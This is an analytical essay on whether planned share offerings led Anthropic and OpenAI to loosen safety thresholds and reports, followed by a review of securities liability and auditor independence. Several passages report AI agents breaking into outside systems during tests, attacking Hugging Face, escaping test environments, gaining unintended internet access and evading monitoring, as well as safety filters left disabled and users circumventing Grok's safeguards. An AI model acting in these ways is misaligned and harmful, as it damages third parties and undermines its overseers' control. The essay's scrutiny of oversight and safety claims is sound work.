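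The May change is the most suspicious. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, it must be able to "functionally substitute" for rare human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says Anthropic reported in August that its models might give relevant groups significant help but had not crossed the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to announce that its models had crossed the threshold.

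But Anthropic made the threshold stricter in another way, since it now covers weapons about as deadly as COVID-19. Crossing it would also have required fairly little of the company, mainly extending its existing protections and advising policymakers, so avoiding the announcement would have spared it bad publicity more than expense. The timing could easily be a coincidence too. Anthropic revised the framework about every 34 days from February to July, so there was roughly a one in five chance that a revision would fall in the week before the filing.

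The July change to the research threshold matters only when progress without AI's help would have slowed. Suppose Anthropic's models improved by 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. They now improve by 12 points a year, but would improve by only 5 without AI. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company would conclude that AI had dramatically accelerated progress, because 12 is more than twice 5. Under version 3.4, it must also compare 12 with twice the earlier rate, which is 20, so the threshold remains uncrossed. Anthropic reasoned that if overall progress is steady, there may be little reason to expect it to accelerate. That argument is fair, but the change also postpones the point at which stronger commitments apply.

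Version 3.4 guarantees at least 200 employees access to the full risk report, whereas previous versions guaranteed it to everyone with regular clearance. The company wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew. But employees who have seen the full text are best placed to object if the public version is misleading.

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the framework as current on 2 December, so it did not revise the framework between July and the IPO. If Anthropic weakened its commitments to please investors, it did so before the public could read its prospectus.

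### What the August risk report disclosed

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, ten weeks before its public filing. The Next Web considered the report's most serious disclosure to be a failure of the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate the models. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models.

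A setting meant for internal use at Anthropic had turned off the filters and the record of flagged messages. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and identified 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that the discovery made it more likely that similar undetected failures existed.

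The company also corrected its first risk report, from February, which had overlooked these platforms. It had called the risk "very low" and now judged that it had been "low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had separately concluded that the February report's evidence did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risks from automated research.

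In August, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The company thought its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating, and senior staff had disagreed about the change, so a company that wanted to reassure investors could have left the rating alone.

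The report was incomplete. Anthropic redacted one incident entirely, although a Claude model that reviewed the draft rated the incident among the most informative about alignment and suggested publishing a less detailed version. A developer also cannot report failures it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz notes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one set of tests, and that Anthropic discovered this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back. He had expected mistakes at least this bad, but he had not expected Anthropic to admit them.

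### The last weeks before Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic was less open with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wrote to the company on 10 August about the break-ins. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that it had not released the logs he wanted or fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits. The company was in registration at the time, and its lawyers may have advised caution. It may also have kept the logs private for security reasons.

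On 19 October, a week before the public filing, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had met a safety goal almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters, and judged that the system at least matched the outsiders who look for such flaws in return for rewards. Anthropic set the goal and assessed the result itself. But the rewards programs used in the comparison ran until 11 September, so the company could not have announced the result much sooner.

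Just before its IPO, Anthropic said it had put part of its safety framework into effect, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. Anthropic had already warned in its amended prospectus that AI might soon dramatically accelerate progress. A company that had moved its research threshold to avoid alarming investors would probably not have announced this right before they paid for their shares.

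Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, saying its safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development. Dario Amodei announced the decision in an essay, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If the company's leaders had already decided on the pause when they sold the shares, buyers would have wanted to know, because fewer new products could mean less revenue. The dates alone don't establish whether they had. But Anthropic announced the pause about two weeks before insiders could sell their next large block of shares, when a company concerned only with its share price would have preferred good news.

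### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also halted work that its investors presumably wanted finished. In August 2026, two months after news of its confidential filing, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios reported that OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access.

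*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) then introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. If OpenAI enforces these reviews, its safety staff will have a chance to delay a profitable launch.

This is evidence against the simple prediction that a company planning to sell shares will avoid every costly precaution. It is weaker evidence against the prediction, suggested by the studies of mines and factories, that stock market pressure weakens protection against rare dangers outsiders can't see. OpenAI acted after a very visible failure. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Customers, regulators and future shareholders all had reason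 to demand a response.

OpenAI also does not expect to list until 2027, so an eleven-day pause in September could hardly affect its offer price. The pause might raise the price by making another break-in less likely. A better test would be whether OpenAI would still stop training a month before its roadshow over a problem that no outsider knows about.

Anthropic responded similarly that summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the break-ins by its own models. Both companies were preparing share offerings, so their behavior does not show what they would have done without one planned.

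### Outside scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on their disclosures about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. A panel of experts grades companies' safety practices for the AI Safety Index. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Techkoll reported that the institute condemned Anthropic just before the company's IPO.

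| Developer | Transparency, May 2024 | Transparency, December 2025 | Safety grade, December 2024 | Safety grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | D+ | C+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | D+ | C |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | F | D |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | D− | D |
| Zhipu | Not scored | Not scored | D | D |

Transparency scores fell at all four companies that were scored twice, while no company's safety grade fell. The average transparency score across all companies dropped from 58 to 41, partly because the questions were tougher. Neither index measures only safety reports.

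The scores give little sign that stock market pressure explains the differences. Meta's transparency score fell the most, although the company was already listed and made no comparable share offering in those months. IBM, which has been listed for more than a century, scored 95 in December 2025, the highest of any company, while xAI, then private, tied for the lowest. These editions came out before SpaceX or Anthropic listed, so they are mainly useful as a baseline for later scores.

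### Rival explanations

Competition probably explains more of the record than fundraising does. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited competitors when they weakened their commitments, and the late reports of 2025 came when developers were releasing models in quick succession. But the two are hard to separate, because a developer needs money to keep up with its rivals and needs a competitive model to raise that money.

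New laws may explain why most reports were on time from late 2025. A European code of practice for AI developers took effect in August 2025, and California's law followed in January 2026. Companies with very different fundraising plans began publishing more promptly, as one would expect if they were responding to a common legal requirement.

Politics may have contributed to version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought sufficient regulation was unlikely, and without regulation, a promise to pause unilaterally puts a company at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US Defense Department that month, so fundraising was not the only pressure on it.

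Some rule changes probably reflect better understanding. Anthropic's definition of automated research needed clarifying because readers could not tell whether "doubling the rate of progress" meant faster improvement in models or more productive researchers. Changes made for this reason should sometimes make the rules stricter and sometimes looser, as Anthropic's did. But a company can find a real flaw in a rule and still hurry to fix it because the rule is about to become inconvenient.

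Only two of these US developers have completed an IPO since they began publishing safety reports. If each had a 50% chance of weakening its framework in the six months before its IPO for unrelated reasons, there would be a 25% chance that both did. Funding rounds provide more cases, but private investors can ask for information that never appears in a public report, so a developer has less to gain from distorting that report.

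Anthropic's next risk report may be more informative than another comparison of past dates. Anthropic's framework requires it to publish the report between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. The lockup releases shares held by staff and early investors in four stages from 15 December to 2 February, so the company can choose whether to publish before, between or after the dates when they may sell.

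## Liability for false or incomplete safety statements

Investors and the SEC can sue a listed AI developer for misleading investors about the safety of its models, even in a report it published voluntarily. But US law is lenient toward companies that offer vague reassurance or stay silent, and penalties usually come years after the company has raised its money.

### Two routes to court

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue a company over its registration statement without proving intent. It covers material errors and omissions of material facts that SEC rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. If an investor paid $83 a share and the price has fallen to $60 by the time of the lawsuit, damages start at $23 a share. But if the company proves that a general market slump caused $15 of the fall, it owes only $8 a share. Investors lose the right to sue three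 years after the offering, even if they have not discovered the error.

Section 11 does not cover a system card or risk report unless the company makes it part of the registration statement. Otherwise, investors would have to rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on deception in connection with buying or selling securities. The rule applies to blog posts and interviews as well as official filings, and to private share sales as well as public ones. But investors must prove that the company deceived them deliberately or recklessly, and that the deception caused their losses.

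Investors who sue over a false statement usually don't have to prove that they read it. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court let investors argue that a share price reflects whatever the company has said publicly, so anyone who pays that price relies on the statement. The company can rebut this by showing that the statement did not affect the price, which might be easy for a passage deep inside a system card.

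Proving intent is harder, because investors normally can't demand internal documents until a judge has found their allegations strong enough. They depend on regulators, leaks and former employees. One possible witness is a former xAI engineer who says the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported his claim the day before SpaceX's shares began trading.

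The SEC has an easier task because it can penalize a company under Section 17(a) of the 1933 act for mere negligence in what it told buyers of its securities.

### Opinions, silence and traceable shares

Many safety claims are opinions, such as a judgment that a risk is "very low". The Supreme Court considered when companies are liable for opinions in a 2015 case about Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes. Omnicare had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors will assume that a company has made a reasonable inquiry before giving a legal opinion, so it may be liable if it never consulted a lawyer, or ignored its lawyers' advice, and didn't say so. *Omnicare* was a Section 11 case, but lower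 courts have applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5 too.

In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can use Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements against half-truths but not against pure silence, even if SEC rules required the company to speak. The case involved a subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, which a coming international rule would largely drive out of shipping. The company didn't discuss the rule with investors, and its shares fell about 41% after it revealed that customers were leaving. The Court explained the distinction with the example of a child who eats a whole cake: admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth, while saying nothing is pure silence.

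Section 11 covers pure silence where SEC rules required disclosure. Outside the registration statement, though, a developer that publishes no safety report faces less risk of investor lawsuits than one that publishes an incomplete one.

The Court also limited Section 11 in 2023, when it held that investors in Slack, a workplace messaging company, had to show they had bought shares sold under the registration statement they were suing over. Slack had listed without an ordinary IPO, so about 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones could trade from the first day. Buyers on the exchange could not tell which kind they had bought.

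Anthropic's unusual lockup may have reduced the number of investors who can sue under Section 11. In an ordinary IPO, the lockup keeps other shares off the market for months, so anyone who buys in that time can trace their shares to the offering and sue. Anthropic allowed some insiders to sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, alongside the 980 million in the offering. Unless its registration statement also covered the insiders' shares, as many as 24% of the shares available that day came from outside the offering. Investors who bought directly from the underwriters can still trace their shares, but people who bought on the exchange may not be able to. In 2005, a federal appeals court refused to let investors rely on probability, even though more than 90% of the shares on the market had come from the offering they were suing over.

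### Three sentences about a model

Courts call vague optimism "puffery" and dismiss lawsuits over it. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna because its statements about integrity and legal compliance were too general. Specific claims carry more legal risk. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, a judge let shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy sue over its safety claims, which included accident rates, and the case settled for $265 million.

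The table applies these tests to three invented sentences.

| Sentence | Type | What could make the company liable |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Puffery | Almost nothing |
| "We believe our model is very unlikely to help a novice build a biological weapon." | Opinion | The company doesn't believe it, never tested the model with novices, or hid contrary findings by its own testers |
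| "Our filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests in testing." | Fact | The figure is wrong, or the company doesn't mention that it tested only easy requests |

Liability also depends on where the sentence appears. Suppose the filter blocked 89% of requests but somebody mistyped the figure. If the error is in the prospectus and is material, the company is liable under Section 11. If the error is in a system card, investors would probably lose under Rule 10b-5 because nobody meant to deceive them.

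The sentence about the filter is the most useful of the three to readers, and the one about values carries the least legal risk for the company.

### Vale's dam certificates

The SEC has already treated misleading safety reports as securities fraud. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. Its owner, the mining company Vale, had securities trading in New York. The SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated several dam safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates, starting in 2016.

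According to the SEC's complaint, quoted in the enforcement database NYU SEED, Vale knowingly used unreliable laboratory data, hid information from its safety auditors and removed auditors who threatened its certificates. It also suppressed findings by its own experts, according to the law firm Shearman's *Brazilian Mining Company To Pay $55.9 Million To Settle SEC Charges* (2023). In 2018 the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified the dam after calculating a safety factor (the dam's strength divided by the load on it) of 1.09, although experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

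Vale told investors in its sustainability reports and other public documents that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that all its dams had certificates of stability. It raised more than $1 billion in US debt markets while it was allegedly hiding the danger. The dam collapse cut its market value by more than $4 billion.

The SEC sued Vale under Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a). Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). This included a $25 million penalty, $25 million in surrendered gains and $5.9 million in interest. Vale neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

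That payment was less than 6% of what Vale had raised, and it came more than four years after the collapse. Vale paid far more for the damage itself, including about $7 billion under a 2021 agreement with the state of Minas Gerais. An AI developer might escape liability for damage if nobody could establish which model had contributed to a disaster.

The case suggests that securities law can apply to safety claims even when a company publishes them in a separate, voluntary report. But Vale's certificates were easier to challenge than most AI safety judgments would be, because engineers broadly agree on how to calculate a dam's stability, while there is no comparable standard for deciding when the risk from a misaligned model is "low". The SEC also sued only after the dam had failed.

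### Boeing and Cruise

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down, killing 189 people. A month later, Boeing announced that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. The SEC later said that Boeing knew the software posed a continuing safety problem when it made the announcement.

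In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, about 0.2% of its 2018 revenue, to settle the SEC's charges, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million. Neither admitted or denied wrongdoing. The SEC needed to show only negligence. Boeing's statement sounds like puffery, but the company made it in answer to a specific safety question and allegedly knew otherwise. Because Boeing settled, no court decided whether that was enough to make it liable.

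Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, told regulators a half-truth about an AI system. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driverless car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the collision to the federal road safety regulator but left out the dragging.

In 2024 Cruise paid the regulator $1.5 million and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. Losing its permit hurt the company much more. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars three weeks after the accident, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business the year after the suspension, citing its cost and the competition. The power to take a product off the road is a stronger threat than a fine of this size, and a regulator can use it faster than a court can act.

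### Whether lawsuits deter distortion

Lawsuits can deter distortion only if they fall mainly on the companies that distort most, and some evidence suggests they do. DuCharme, Malatesta and Sefcik (2004) found that abnormal accruals were unusually high around share offerings, and highest at companies whose investors later sued. Those companies' accruals also reversed more sharply, and their shares performed worse. Settlements were larger when abnormal accruals had been higher.

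This does not show that the threat of a lawsuit made anyone more honest. Investors sue when prices fall, and a company that expanded too fast could have high accruals and a falling share price without having misled anyone.

Changes in the law provide better evidence, but the results conflict. Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei (2019) studied court decisions that made it easier or harder for investors to sue. When the risk of a lawsuit fell, companies published fewer earnings forecasts, especially of bad news. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) found that companies disclosed more after states restricted derivative suits, which shareholders bring against directors on the company's behalf. The results may differ because managers release bad news early to avoid fraud suits, while directors who fear personal liability are cautious about saying anything.

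Being sued does not seem to make companies more open. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) examined 827 securities class actions, in which a few investors sue on behalf of many, and found that the companies generally gave investors less information afterwards.

Critics object that penalties are too small to deter anyone. Suppose a false safety claim raised Anthropic's offer price by $1, bringing in an extra $956 million. If investors had a 20% chance of winning a settlement that repaid 7% of their $980 million loss, a fairly typical share, the expected payment would be about $14 million. Insurers often cover much of a settlement and the company's current shareholders bear most of the rest, so the managers who approved the claim may pay nothing.

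Damage to a company's reputation can cost it much more than legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for financial misrepresentation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus $2.71 from damage to its reputation and $0.36 from legal penalties. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found almost no reputational loss when companies broke environmental laws. Customers and investors seem to punish a company less for harming strangers than for cheating them. If an AI developer's false safety claim endangered mainly outsiders, legal penalties would have to provide more of the deterrent.

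The threat of lawsuits can also make disclosures vaguer. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticize risk-factor disclosures that were longer and more standardized. A lawyer who knows this has little reason to recommend a short, specific warning about an AI model.

### Arbitration instead of class actions

Since September 2025, companies going public have been freer to make shareholders take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. The SEC had long discouraged clauses requiring this. It could do so because companies usually ask it to set the date their registration statement takes effect, and it must consider investor protection in deciding. The SEC's *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025) announced that arbitration clauses would no longer affect that decision, provided the company disclosed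 them properly.

The SEC based the change on Supreme Court decisions favoring arbitration. In one of them, the Court enforced an arbitration agreement even though pursuing a claim alone would have cost more than the claim was worth. The SEC acknowledged that such clauses might "deter or prevent some investors" from suing. An investor who has lost $5,000 won't spend $500,000 on lawyers and experts, but 100,000 such investors have a joint claim worth $500 million. *SpaceX’s IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*, published by Labaton, a law firm that represents investors, says that class actions returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement.

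SpaceX was the first major company to use the new policy in an IPO, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Its bylaws send shareholders' claims to a Texas business court. Federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over Rule 10b-5 claims, so the Texas court cannot hear them and the bylaws send them to arbitration instead, as the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). Section 11 claims stay in the Texas court. Shareholders may not bring class actions in court or in arbitration, and this ban also protects the underwriters.

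The ban may not be enforceable. Manesh thinks it has a stronger legal basis in arbitration, where federal law supports it, than in the Texas court. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said that shareholders would certainly challenge the bylaws and that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. To limit that problem, SpaceX can pause similar claims while the first is decided, but the result does not bind the other shareholders.

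New York's state and city comptrollers and California's public pension fund objected to the arbitration clause in a letter before the IPO, as The Texas Lawbook reported. Shareholders have decisively rejected every arbitration proposal put to them, and managers have opposed the proposals too, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Past, Present, and Likely Future of Shareholder Arbitration* (2026). But a company going public can adopt its bylaws before outside shareholders have a vote.

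Investors pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to stay in Delaware, which protects shareholders' access to the courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Anthropic went public as a Delaware company. Lawyers disagree about whether a 2025 change to Delaware law bans arbitration of federal securities claims. *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that it doesn't, because the statute never mentions arbitration of such claims. A rebuttal on the same forum (2026) argues that the statute covers federal claims that people bring as stockholders, which make up most securities class actions.

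### Lawsuits over AI safety claims

Investors who sue over AI safety claims must overcome all these obstacles. In 2023 Tesla shareholders alleged that the company and Elon Musk had overstated the safety of its driver-assistance software. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, partly because many of the statements were about future plans, and the safe harbour can protect such statements. Other shareholders sued in August 2025 over safety claims about Tesla's robotaxis.

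State governments have moved faster against frontier developers, using consumer protection law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments. It says OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

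Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and related companies a week later over sexualized images that people had made with Grok, including images of children. Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safeguards and failed to disclose known risks (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). SpaceX's AI business replied that the users had deliberately circumvented its safeguards and said it had promptly tightened them.

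These states do not have to find an investor who lost money, trace shares or prove that a safety claim moved a share price. SpaceX's prospectus warnings about Grok may help it against shareholders, but they don't protect it against consumers who never saw them. Oregon could even cite the warnings as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

The California case could also affect OpenAI's IPO. If the company really has lost control of its agents more than 80 times but warns investors only that this "could" happen, it would repeat the mistake that cost Alphabet $350 million.

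## Auditors of accounts and of safety claims

Investors usually sue after they have lost money, but an auditor can object before a company sells its shares. Auditors report more honestly when the company they check cannot choose or dismiss them, and when somebody checks their work. The best evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India. AI developers mostly choose their own safety evaluators, and hardly anyone checks the evaluators' work. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House to use outside auditors, but the agreement does not specify how independent those auditors must be.

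### What a financial auditor checks

A company's auditor gives an opinion on whether its accounts follow accounting standards and are free of material errors. Suppose a company reports that customers owe it $200 million. The auditor might ask some of those customers to confirm their debts, check whether they paid after the end of the year, and compare the managers' estimate of bad debts with past losses. Auditors test only samples, so an audit makes a large error unlikely but does not rule it out.

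The auditor's opinion does not cover the safety claims in a prospectus. Underwriters usually also ask the auditor for a "comfort letter", in which the auditor compares other figures in the prospectus with the company's accounting records. This comparison could expose a wrong sales figure, but the records contain nothing that would confirm or refute a claim about a model's safeguards.

A safety failure matters to a financial auditor only if it might cost the company money. If an AI model breaks into another company's systems, the auditor asks whether a lawsuit is likely and whether the developer has set aside enough money for one. The auditor has no reason to test whether the model would break in again.

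### Liability, control audits and inspections

Auditors seem to be stricter when investors can easily sue them. Section 11 makes auditors liable for careless mistakes in a prospectus's accounts, whereas investors who sue over a later annual report generally have to prove intent or recklessness. In 2008 Ramgopal Venkataraman, Joseph Weber and Michael Willenborg compared companies' audited accounts from before and after their IPOs. Accruals were lower in the earlier accounts, where auditors faced the greater legal risk, and auditors charged more for that work. Stricter auditing may not explain the whole difference, because companies that spend IPO money on inventory have higher accruals afterwards. But the result fits the evidence that companies rarely inflate the accounts in their prospectuses by much.

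The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts from investors. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit and another $27 million from consulting and other services, so it risked losing a large client if it objected to Enron's accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also introduced audits of companies' financial controls and created a public body to inspect auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

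Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies inflated accruals increasingly until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and less after it, although they then turned more to real spending cuts. Comparing the periods before and after the act cannot show which part of it worked. Managers may also have become more cautious simply because they had watched Enron's executives go on trial.

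Peter Iliev's 2010 study isolated the effect of the rules on controls, which are routines for preventing or catching errors, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay complying, so Iliev compared companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported more conservative earnings. But their audit fees roughly doubled, and on balance the rules reduced the market value of small companies.

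Congress later permanently exempted small companies from the auditor's part of this work, leaving managers to assess their own controls. In 2017 Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that about 9% of the exempt companies in their sample had wrongly reported that their controls were effective, and that the resulting losses exceeded the audit fees that exempt companies saved. Their results make the exemption look worse than Iliev's do, but both studies suggest that auditors catch control problems that managers would not report themselves.

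Inspecting the auditors also helped. Before 2002, audit firms reviewed one another. As PCAOB inspections reached different auditors at different times, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices reacted when a company's earnings differed from analysts' forecasts, since investors should react more to figures they trust. After inspections began, the reaction grew by almost 20% compared with foreign companies whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. For example, a surprise that would have moved a share price by 5% before inspections would move it by almost 6% afterward.

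The effect was stronger at companies exempt from control audits, so those audits do not explain it. Gipper and colleagues could not separate the inspections from the new standards and penalties that came with them, and did not weigh the benefits against the costs. They also measured investors' trust rather than the accuracy of the accounts.

In 2023, inspectors still found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they examined, though they deliberately pick risky ones. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, cheated by obtaining confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and improving the paperwork beforehand. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

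### Exemptions for smaller companies

The JOBS Act of 2012 relaxed the rules for companies going public in the United States. A company with annual revenue below the current limit of $1.235 billion can list with two years of audited accounts instead of three, disclose less about executives' pay and adopt new accounting standards later. It can also skip the audit of its internal financial controls for up to five years.

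Michael Dambra, Laura Field and Matthew Gustafson estimated in 2015 that the act led to about 21 more IPOs a year. Mary Barth, Wayne Landsman and Daniel Taylor found in 2017 that companies eligible for the exemptions had larger first-day gains and more volatile share prices, which suggests that investors were less sure what the shares were worth.

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX are far too big for any of these exemptions. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1.3 billion a week. But even a large company normally doesn't need a control audit until its second annual report. For Anthropic that will be the report for 2027, due in early 2028. The releases from its lockup should be over by then.

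That audit will cover only the controls over financial reporting. An equivalent audit of safety controls might have caught the eleven-month failure of Anthropic's biological weapons filters on its contractors' platforms. The auditor could have found the failure by sending a few forbidden requests from each platform, which requires no theory of AI risk.

### An experiment with polluting factories

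The Indian state of Gujarat has required environmental audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, renewable every two years. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor who submitted false readings could lose its certificate.

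Before starting the experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) learned that everyone involved regarded the factories' pollution audits as unreliable. Factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

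All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part for two years. The researchers chose half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from an independent agency repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
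- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the repeated ones.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the agency also repeated readings at some of these factories, so the researchers could compare them with what the auditors had reported. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

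Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories assigned to them than at those that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from hiring more honest people.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings typically varied by 100 units from one factory to another, that would be a drop of 21 units. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because accurate audits gave them reason to fear the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for factories far above the limit.

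Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. Accuracy improved further when auditors' pay began to depend on it, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers changed pay for all the auditors in the new system at once. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Credit ratings raise the same problem. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study that compared one such agency with a competitor paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business to lose.

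### Who chooses, pays and checks AI evaluators

Current practice is far from Gujarat's new system, as Anthropic's safety framework shows. The framework requires an outside review only in limited circumstances, such as when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. When Anthropic introduced these reviews, it said the reviewers would know AI safety well, have no major conflicts of interest and see a report with few or no redactions. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and they start from the company's own account of its tests.

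METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's risk reports. Its stated policy is not to take payment from developers for evaluations, which avoids one conflict of interest, although it accepts free access to their models. METR disputed the "very low" rating in the first report, and Anthropic let it publish this criticism, so an evaluator can be honest even when the developer chose it. The researchers in Gujarat, however, did not have to rely on auditors being unusually principled.

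Government institutes do not depend on developers for money either. Since 2024, British and American institutes have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements. But government evaluators may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the American institute, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the institute is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. An administration might want a harsh report on a developer it had quarreled with, or a mild one if it had promised American dominance in AI.

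| | Gujarat's new system | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Researchers, by lot | Anthropic | The developer and the government, by agreement |
| Who pays | A central fund | METR's donors | Taxpayers |
| Access | Three visits a year to take readings | In August, the internal version of the report | Negotiated for each model |
| Who controls the report | The auditor, who also sends it to the regulator | METR, but Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it | The institute, within its agreement |
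| Who checks the evaluator | An agency that repeats 20% of readings | Nobody formally | The government |

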